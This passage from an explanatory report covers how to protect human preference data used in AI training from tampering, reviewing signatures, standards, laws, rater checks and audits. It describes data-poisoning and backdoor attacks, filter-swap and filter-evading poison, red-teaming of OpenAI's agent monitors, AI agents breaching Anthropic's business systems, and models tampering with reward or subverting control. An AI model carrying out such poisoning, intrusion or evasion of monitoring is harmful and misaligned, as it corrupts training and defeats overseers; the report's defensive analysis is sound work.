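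The paper is mainly about models and doesn't deal with human feedback specifically, but its approach also works for datasets, and its advice on timing is useful here. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and checking signatures as close as possible to use, since an insider could tamper with the material in between. A vendor that signs only its weekly export would be vouching for whatever the database contained that day, including any labels altered earlier in the week.

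CoSAI also argues that attackers must compromise more than one party to hide their involvement, for example the system that produces a file and the one that manages the signing keys. This holds only if the two systems are separate. If one pipeline both builds and signs files, an intruder who controls it can give a malicious file a valid signature.

Harmless changes can make a signature fail too. For example, software can reorder a record's fields, which changes its hash. To prevent this, signers first put each record into a fixed "canonical" form. An Internet-Draft on records for legal AI, published through the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, specifies such a form and requires hash chains, signatures and timestamps. It also requires a record of who acted, on what input, in what context and with what outcome. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so the draft has no official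 standing.

The context recorded with each piece of feedback should include the text on the rater's screen. The developer can save a hash of each response when the model produces it, and the annotation page can report a hash of what it displayed. A mismatch would reveal a cut-off or substituted response. However, a compromised page could display one text and report the hash of another, so this check works better against faults than against a capable attacker.

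Similar techniques already exist for photographs and video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to datasets, with cryptographic information that can indicate tampering.

### OWASP's requirements for labelling

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* turns some of these techniques into requirements that an auditor can test. OWASP is a community best known for its work on web application security. Its standard is a voluntary checklist of 191 requirements, divided into three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, Level 2 adds requirements for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for systems that need to withstand sophisticated attacks, such as those in critical infrastructure. The current stable release is version 1.0.

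The first chapter covers training data. In March 2026, while version 1.0 was still a draft, its part on labelling had four requirements, though their wording may have changed before release:

- At Level 1, labelling platforms control access and keep audit logs of all labelling. They also export raters' identities with the dataset, so that the developer can trace every preference pair to a specific, verified person throughout training.
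- At Level 2, hashes or digital signatures protect labels and feedback records, including RLHF preference pairs.
- Also at Level 2, the audit logs are tamper-evident and the platform guards against unauthorised changes.
- A further Level 2 requirement is to remove, anonymise or encrypt sensitive information in labels.

Contributors added the references to preference pairs and exported identities in that March revision. Earlier versions covered only labels and annotation data in general.

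A platform that meets only Level 1 would have a name beside each label but might have no way to tell whether someone had changed either. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2, which addresses that gap by requiring hashes or signatures. A plain hash would meet that requirement, but someone who alters a label can calculate a new hash unless another party holds the old one.

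A rented account could still meet the requirement to trace each pair to a verified person. A log of all labelling may also leave out what the page displayed, who edited the instructions, or who assigned the task. Liu and colleagues found that these could influence a model even when every rater is honest.

OWASP suggests using the standard in procurement, which may be its most practical use here. A developer could cite the standard's numbered requirements for tamper-evident logs and signed pairs, then ask suppliers for evidence that they meet them.

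### Protecting the files and the filters

Banerjee and Aarne's report on AI integrity recommends protecting stored training data with a wider set of controls, including write-once storage, approval by more than one person for any change, and copies in different places. It also recommends regularly recalculating the hashes, since a saved hash can't be used to detect changes until someone compares it with the data.

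They also suggest logging every filter and conversion. Such a log would have helped anyone investigating the faulty scores in UltraFeedback. It would also record the filtering choices that Ghafouri and colleagues found could reverse the majority's verdict on many prompts. They want developers to note which model produced each example of model-written data. This is also relevant to human feedback when raters consult chatbots, although the developer would have to know that raters had done so.

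An attacker may also target the filter itself. Banerjee and Aarne describe "algorithm swap attacks", in which someone replaces a data filter with a less accurate one. Their remedies include requiring several people to approve updates and running canary tests, in which the developer plants malicious examples that a working filter should catch. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among teams so that no single insider understands them all. They concede that this could make the filters worse and give more power to the few people who still know the whole system.

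They recommend extra scrutiny for data from outside companies such as Scale AI. But they write that researchers still need to work out how a vendor could credibly assure customers that the data is intact, perhaps through auditable custody records or cryptographic guarantees. The components exist, as the three-record chain shows. The difficulty is presumably getting companies with separate systems and commercial secrets to use them together.

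OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends giving parts of the development environment extra protection by separating the data in them. Separation also makes it harder for a model with access to its training tools to reach the files that hold its feedback.

These records and checks don't cover the last step, when training software turns intact labels into changes to the model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the data and settings at each training step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. They also recommend running automatic tests on every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Such a test might well have stopped OpenAI's GPT-2 run with the reversed sign.

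### Government guidance and law

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI data security (NSA, 2025). The guidance is non-binding and mainly for organisations that use AI. The agencies recommend using digital signatures to authenticate the data used in several kinds of training, including RLHF. They also write that data from user feedback, which would include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's replies, needs the same security standards as other training data.

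The NSA and its partners advise signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. Lasting changes should be added as new entries and documented. If a developer reduced a preference on an eight-point scale to a choice of A or B, both versions would remain, along with the name of whoever made the change. Before each training run, the developer would check the database's certificate and, if the check failed, abort the run and audit the whole database.

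Chinese standards cover the people who handle feedback and the corrections they make in considerable detail. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a translation of a 2024 draft that explicitly covers preference data. Under the draft, each correction record includes the old and new labels, who made each one and when. Different people label, review, arbitrate and supervise a task. Organisations that use remote raters also have to secure each rater's device and network connection, which few other published requirements for feedback mention.

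Chinese authorities issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found its full text when it published the translation, so some details may differ from the draft. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, the standard took effect in November 2025 and is recommended rather than mandatory. CSET points out that the draft treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. A label with a flawless provenance record could therefore still reflect a judgment that the rater had to make for political reasons.

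A related standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), covers annotation more generally. People must check a sample of every batch of ordinary training labels, and raters must redo the batch if the check finds inaccurate content. A reviewer must approve each label meant to make a model safer. This standard is also recommended, but it supports the registration of AI services with the authorities, so companies may have less freedom to ignore it than "recommended" suggests.

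Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, covers data poisoning by name. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" that try to manipulate training data. It doesn't mention raters or preference data, and it doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any other technique.

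This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, as the National Law Review reports. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. For AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to *Article 15*, an annotated online version of the provision.

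Article 15 may also reach fewer feedback channels than its wording on poisoning suggests. It applies to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot isn't one merely because many people use it. The paragraph that mentions poisoning also begins with a duty to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a bribed rater is neither unauthorised nor clearly a third party. A regulator could reply that the sentence on data poisoning has no such limit. Whether the article covers insiders matters because they have the easiest access to preference data.

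Other obligations have applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separately discusses Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable of these models and their physical infrastructure. Protecting the feedback that shapes a model seems a natural part of this, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

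### Testing the judgments themselves

Records can't show whether a rater answered honestly or well, so developers also need checks on the answers. Known-answer tasks work best against random clicking and frequent lying. If a rater falsifies 5% of answers and can't recognise the known-answer tasks, the chance of at least one false answer in 40 of them is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. But an honest rater who makes mistakes on 5% of questions would be just as likely to get at least one wrong. A rater who lies only about one medicine would pass every task on other subjects.

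Test questions also need clear answers, but Wu found that false labels do the most damage on close pairs. A rater could therefore do well on the test and still be unreliable on close pairs.

A developer could test the channel by having a trusted employee enter judgments on the ordinary annotation page, keep a private copy, and compare it with the file the developer receives. If faulty software reversed 1% of labels at random, 300 such judgments would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. An attacker who altered only the labels from certain accounts or on certain topics could easily escape notice.

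To measure agreement, analysts usually correct for the matches that guessing would produce. Cohen's kappa is one such measure for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of pairs, and each chooses A half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The maker of Label Studio recommends kappa for preference data and cites about 0.6 as a common threshold, below which raters have understood the task differently.

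That threshold is too strict for some preferences. Applied mechanically, it would have rejected the judgments of the researchers who designed the task in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project. Two of those researchers agreed on 60% of their choices among four options. Chance agreement would be 25%, so their kappa was about 0.47. Pairs that included a hired labeler agreed 38% to 46% of the time, for a kappa of roughly 0.17 to 0.28.

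A sudden change in agreement between raters is more informative than a low level of agreement. If two raters normally agree on 70% of pairs and software reverses one label in ten at random, agreement falls to about 63%, a drop that would stand out over a thousand pairs. Reversing one label in a hundred lowers agreement only to about 69%, which is well within normal variation. If the software reverses both raters' labels on a pair, agreement doesn't change. Agreement can even rise if raters use the same chatbot or take instructions from the same person.

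In repeat rating, a rater judges the same pair of responses again later. This can reveal guessing, fatigue or a change in the person using the account. The rater shouldn't see their earlier answer, since Wu's participants often justified choices they had never made. Swapping the positions of the responses also exposes anyone who always picks the one on the left.

Asking a rater to repeat a judgment is only a weak check on whether someone has changed the stored label. Suppose raters who are asked twice give the same answer 80% of the time, and someone has reversed 1% of the labels. If a rater's second answer contradicts the stored label, the chance that the label was reversed rises from 1% to only about 4%, because nearly all mismatches come from honest changes of mind. The check also misses raters who lie consistently about a topic and raters who always use the same chatbot, if its answers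 are stable.

### The limits of screening by content

Developers also filter the data for harmful or suspicious material. Banerjee and Aarne show how accurate such a filter would have to be for web text. The 250 documents in Anthropic's backdoor experiment contained about 287,000 tokens (short pieces of text). If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need to supply 287 million tokens to get 287,000 through. That is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

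By the same calculation, filtering protects preference data better, because the datasets are much smaller. To get the 212 conversations that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model past a filter that caught 99%, an attacker would have to submit 21,200, about half the size of the whole dataset, which an ordinary rater could hardly do unnoticed.

The comparison assumes that the text contains something a filter can detect, which may not be true if only the label is false. Attackers can also design the text to look innocent. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

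Two studies from late 2026 add to the doubts. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that, in small models, the harm from poisoned data can depend on the clean data alongside it.

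Despite both results, filters are still useful for catching crude attacks and ordinary low-quality data. But data that passes screening may still have been tampered with. Training methods that tolerate some false labels can limit the damage from what gets through, though they also have weaknesses.

### What each check protects, and its price

| Check | Property it protects | What can escape it | Main cost |
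|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with codes held by another party | Integrity | Labels that were false when they entered | Agreement between two organisations |
| Signature from the rater's device | Integrity and authenticity | A rented account or a compromised device | Managing keys, and a link from each judgment to a person |
| Record of the displayed text | Display fidelity | A compromised page that saves a different text | Storage of possibly private material |
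| Approval of changes by two people | Integrity | Two insiders working together | Delay |
| Test judgments by a trusted employee | Integrity | Changes to selected accounts or topics | Staff time |
| Known-answer tasks | Accuracy | Lies on other topics | Paid work that produces no new labels |
| Agreement between raters | Accuracy | Shared errors and coordinated votes | Paying several people for one pair |
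| Repeat rating | Accuracy, and sometimes authenticity | Consistent lies | Paying twice for one judgment |
| Content filter | Accuracy, mainly of written text | Reversed labels and disguised poison | Loss of honest data |

Calculating hashes takes little computing time. An ordinary laptop could hash the text of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, about 160,000 comparisons, in seconds. CoSAI mentions a tension between security, speed and ease of use, but its paper deals with model files, which can be enormous. For feedback, the delays come from people who have to approve a change or investigate a failed check. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their measures slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

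Having several people judge the same query costs more. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of the queries, which increased the number of answers by about 20%. Lambert gives $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract, and a similar policy might add $100,000 to that if the vendor charges by the answer. This is a reason to concentrate repeated judgments on topics where a few false labels could do serious harm, such as drug interactions.

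How much privacy raters lose depends on which property a developer wants to protect. A hash chain can protect integrity without any new information about raters. Authenticity is harder to protect without watching people more closely, and noyb's complaints against Scale AI show how contentious that can be. Because OWASP requires identities to stay with the data throughout training, more people at more companies could also learn who made each judgment.

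The vendor could reduce that exposure by keeping the names to itself and giving the developer only a code for each rater. A plain hash of the name or email address wouldn't be safe, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match. Even for Mercor's nearly five million experts, this would take seconds. Random codes avoid this problem, but if each rater keeps the same code, a coordinator can still learn how that rater tends to judge.

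Permanent logs can also conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. The NSA and its partners recommend a database that only allows additions, but acknowledge that organisations may need to remove old material. If the chain uses random codes in place of names and the names are kept in a separate file, the vendor can delete a name without breaking the chain. The developer can then still show that nobody altered the label, but can no longer ask the person who made it about it.

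## What red-team tests and audits have shown

A developer can have hash chains, signatures and logs without knowing whether they would stop an attacker. For example, it may not know whether someone at its data vendor could reverse the warfarin label unnoticed, or whether enough such reversals would change the model. Laboratory experiments, reports of software flaws, authorised attacks and audits each provide only part of the answer.

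### Four kinds of evidence

In a laboratory experiment, researchers copy part of the training pipeline, corrupt the copy and measure what the resulting model does. The poisoning experiments with Anthropic's public comparisons worked this way. Such experiments can show how many false labels it takes to change a particular model, and other researchers can repeat them with a different model or dataset. But the researchers give themselves access that a real attacker would have to obtain, so the results don't show that anyone could get false labels into a company's training run.

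A flaw report describes a mistake in a particular version of a program and what someone would need to exploit it. So the Label Studio advisories don't show which companies run the affected versions, what other barriers an intruder would meet there, or whether altered labels would affect a model.

In an authorised attack, the owner of a working system lets a team try to break in under agreed rules. Security engineers usually call this a penetration test if the team looks for flaws, and a red-team exercise if the team imitates a particular kind of opponent and also tests whether the defenders notice. If the team reverses a label at the vendor and the developer accepts the batch, this proves that the attack was possible at the time of the test.

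A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the result depends on who tried and for how long. Banerjee and Aarne, using a scale from RAND, describe a standard operation by a leading foreign intelligence agency as about 100 people working for roughly a year with up to $10 million. A system that three consultants fail to break into over two weeks might still not withstand such an operation.

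An audit of controls compares a company's rules with its records. Auditors might confirm that two people must approve any change to a stored label, then examine a sample of past changes to see whether two people did. An intruder who bypassed the approval system might not appear in those records. Small samples also miss rare lapses. If staff skipped the second approval for 2% of changes, an auditor who examined 25 changes would have only about a 40% chance of finding a lapse.

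Researchers have poisoned copies of Llama 2, Label Studio has had serious flaws, and an intruder has downloaded data from Mercor. Because this evidence comes from different systems, it doesn't show that someone could corrupt a particular company's model through its feedback.

### Attacks on working systems

There is little public information about authorised attacks on the working feedback systems of AI developers or data vendors. The study of vote rigging on Chatbot Arena tested its attacks only on an offline copy of the votes. AlgorithmWatch's reporters did approach a working platform, Outlier, but they were investigating the trade in accounts.

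A developer could run a more direct test by setting up a project whose labels will never go into training and letting a team try to change some of them between the rater and the training file. The developer would record how much access the team needed, how many altered labels arrived, and how long it took anyone to notice. Audits and experiments on copies can't measure the last two.

Without published results, outsiders can't tell how hard it would be to tamper with a company's feedback, or whether one vendor protects it better than another. The lack of published results doesn't mean the systems are weak or untested. Companies often keep penetration test results private, partly because a list of weaknesses would help attackers.

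Two recent cases involved OpenAI's internal systems, though neither was a test of human feedback. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), based on three weeks of authorised work at the company, reported several weaknesses in how OpenAI had monitored its own AI agents up to 21 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

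That change could help the company catch a model tampering with its reward during training, but it wouldn't reveal whether someone at a vendor had altered the labels beforehand. OpenAI has also said it patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim when Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) appeared.

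In the other case, the security startup Cathedral reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours, through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relays a report in *The Washington Post*. The two sides disagree about whether the intrusion was proper research.

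Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described the information as limited and related only to IT, sales and human resources. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

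Cathedral has an interest in making its agents look formidable, and Anthropic in making the intrusion look small, but they agree that outsiders got in and read internal records. Anthropic said that the intrusion did not compromise users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. That list does not include human feedback, and neither does the data Cathedral reportedly reached. The case therefore provides no evidence that the agents could read training labels, let alone change them.

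Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to corporate systems is already an enormous problem for everyone. This applies to human feedback when a developer connects a vendor's annotation platform to its own servers.

### What vendors' certificates cover

Vendors often answer customers' security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both come from audits of controls, and neither was designed for human feedback.

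For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against American Institute of Certified Public Accountants criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include the others. The most relevant category to labels is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. A vendor whose export software reversed some labels could still receive a favourable report if it covered only security.

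In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report provides better evidence because the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, though this evidence still depends on samples.

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing information security. The company has to assess its risks, choose controls and keep reviewing them. The company also defines which parts of the business the certificate covers and states which of the standard's listed controls it has left out.

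With either document, a customer needs to check what the auditors examined, because they may have covered the vendor's offices and cloud accounts but not the laptops of freelance raters. A SOC 2 report can also exclude the controls of subcontractors, such as a hosting company, and list precautions that customers must take themselves. The full report normally goes only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential, so the public may see only a badge on the vendor's website.

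Even a wide-ranging audit of this kind wouldn't establish that raters answered honestly, because a bribed rater can give dishonest answers without bypassing any access controls. A customer that wants assurance about preference pairs in particular could also ask the auditor to check against OWASP's requirements for labelling.

### What outside evaluators can see

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such evaluators could examine how a developer protects its feedback, if their access allows it.

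In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The pledge could cover the feedback channel, which is arguably part of a training pipeline.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

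METR's access at Anthropic is roughly that of the company's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Employees in different jobs can see different things, so whether METR can inspect stored labels or annotation software probably depends on whether that team can. Access to Anthropic's systems also wouldn't automatically include access to a data vendor's.

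OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* doesn't mention human feedback data or the tools raters use.

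The training transcripts might show a model exploiting its reward, but they would probably not show whether anyone had altered a human judgment. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce has promised to report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so a request for feedback records would become public whether or not OpenAI granted it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its people to spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their own alignment or control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether reasoning about it would be detectable. The training question is the most relevant to human feedback, since rewards based on human judgments could encourage subversion. But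 they could answer it without checking that the judgments used in training match those the raters submitted.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

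Evaluators may also learn more than they can publish. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR has assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers. After the company declined to share the unredacted report, Byrne's letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asked it to give the report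 to a British parliamentary committee in confidence.

A report on feedback security could run into the same problem, with the further reason that details might help an attacker. Evaluators could probably still publish some useful facts, such as whether they examined write access to preference data and whether they compared a sample of stored labels with the vendor's copies.

Gyges doubts that METR can act as a real check, arguing that it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. These objections apply more to METR's ability to force changes than to its ability to discover problems. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators of feedback channels would need to understand annotation software and vendors' working practices as well as AI models.

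### A proposal for government-led exercises

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund regular attacks on AI companies' systems, with the companies' agreement at first. They argue that the companies' security teams have limited resources and must keep up with rapid development, while federal agencies have decades of experience with hostile states and insiders.

Banerjee and Aarne cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US military exercise in 1997. An NSA team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team found the defences inadequate, and its work helped bring about what eventually became US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne hope that similar exercises would expose weaknesses in AI development before a real attacker does, and create pressure to fix them.

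One proposal is to run two separate exercises, because few teams are expert in both network intrusion and machine learning. Teams from intelligence agencies would try to reach training data, computing clusters and development pipelines. Private security companies would start with some access and try to sabotage a model or give it hidden behaviour.

The private teams would start with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and lose some of these advantages in each later round. In a test of human feedback, a team might start with permission to edit the export file and end with only one rater's account. If the attack stopped working in a later round, the developer would learn which restriction had stopped it.

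The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for leading developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

Banerjee and Aarne want the machine-learning teams to work on a replica of the pipeline, because attacking a real training run could damage the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing. But they aren't confident that a replica would be realistic enough. Realism may be even harder to achieve for human feedback, because the replica would also need raters, project managers and vendor staff who behave as they do in ordinary work. Banerjee and Aarne also don't know how to test the poisoning of web text, since later training might remove its effects. This is less of a problem for preference data, which enters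 at a later stage.

Splitting the exercises also has a drawback. One team could show that it can reach the stored labels, and another that false labels change a model, without anyone establishing that the first team's access would be enough for the second team's attack. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving the second team only the access the first team had gained.

The plan also lists AI companies as the participants, with no mention of data vendors, although many labels pass through vendors' systems. Unless a developer brought its vendors into the exercise, the teams could test the developer's own servers thoroughly without testing the systems where raters submit their work.

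Companies might hesitate to let intelligence agencies look for flaws in their systems, because those agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the test results so that they don't help attackers, and sharing anonymised lessons among the participating companies. That is a sensible precaution, but raters, smaller developers and the public still wouldn't know which feedback systems had withstood an attack.
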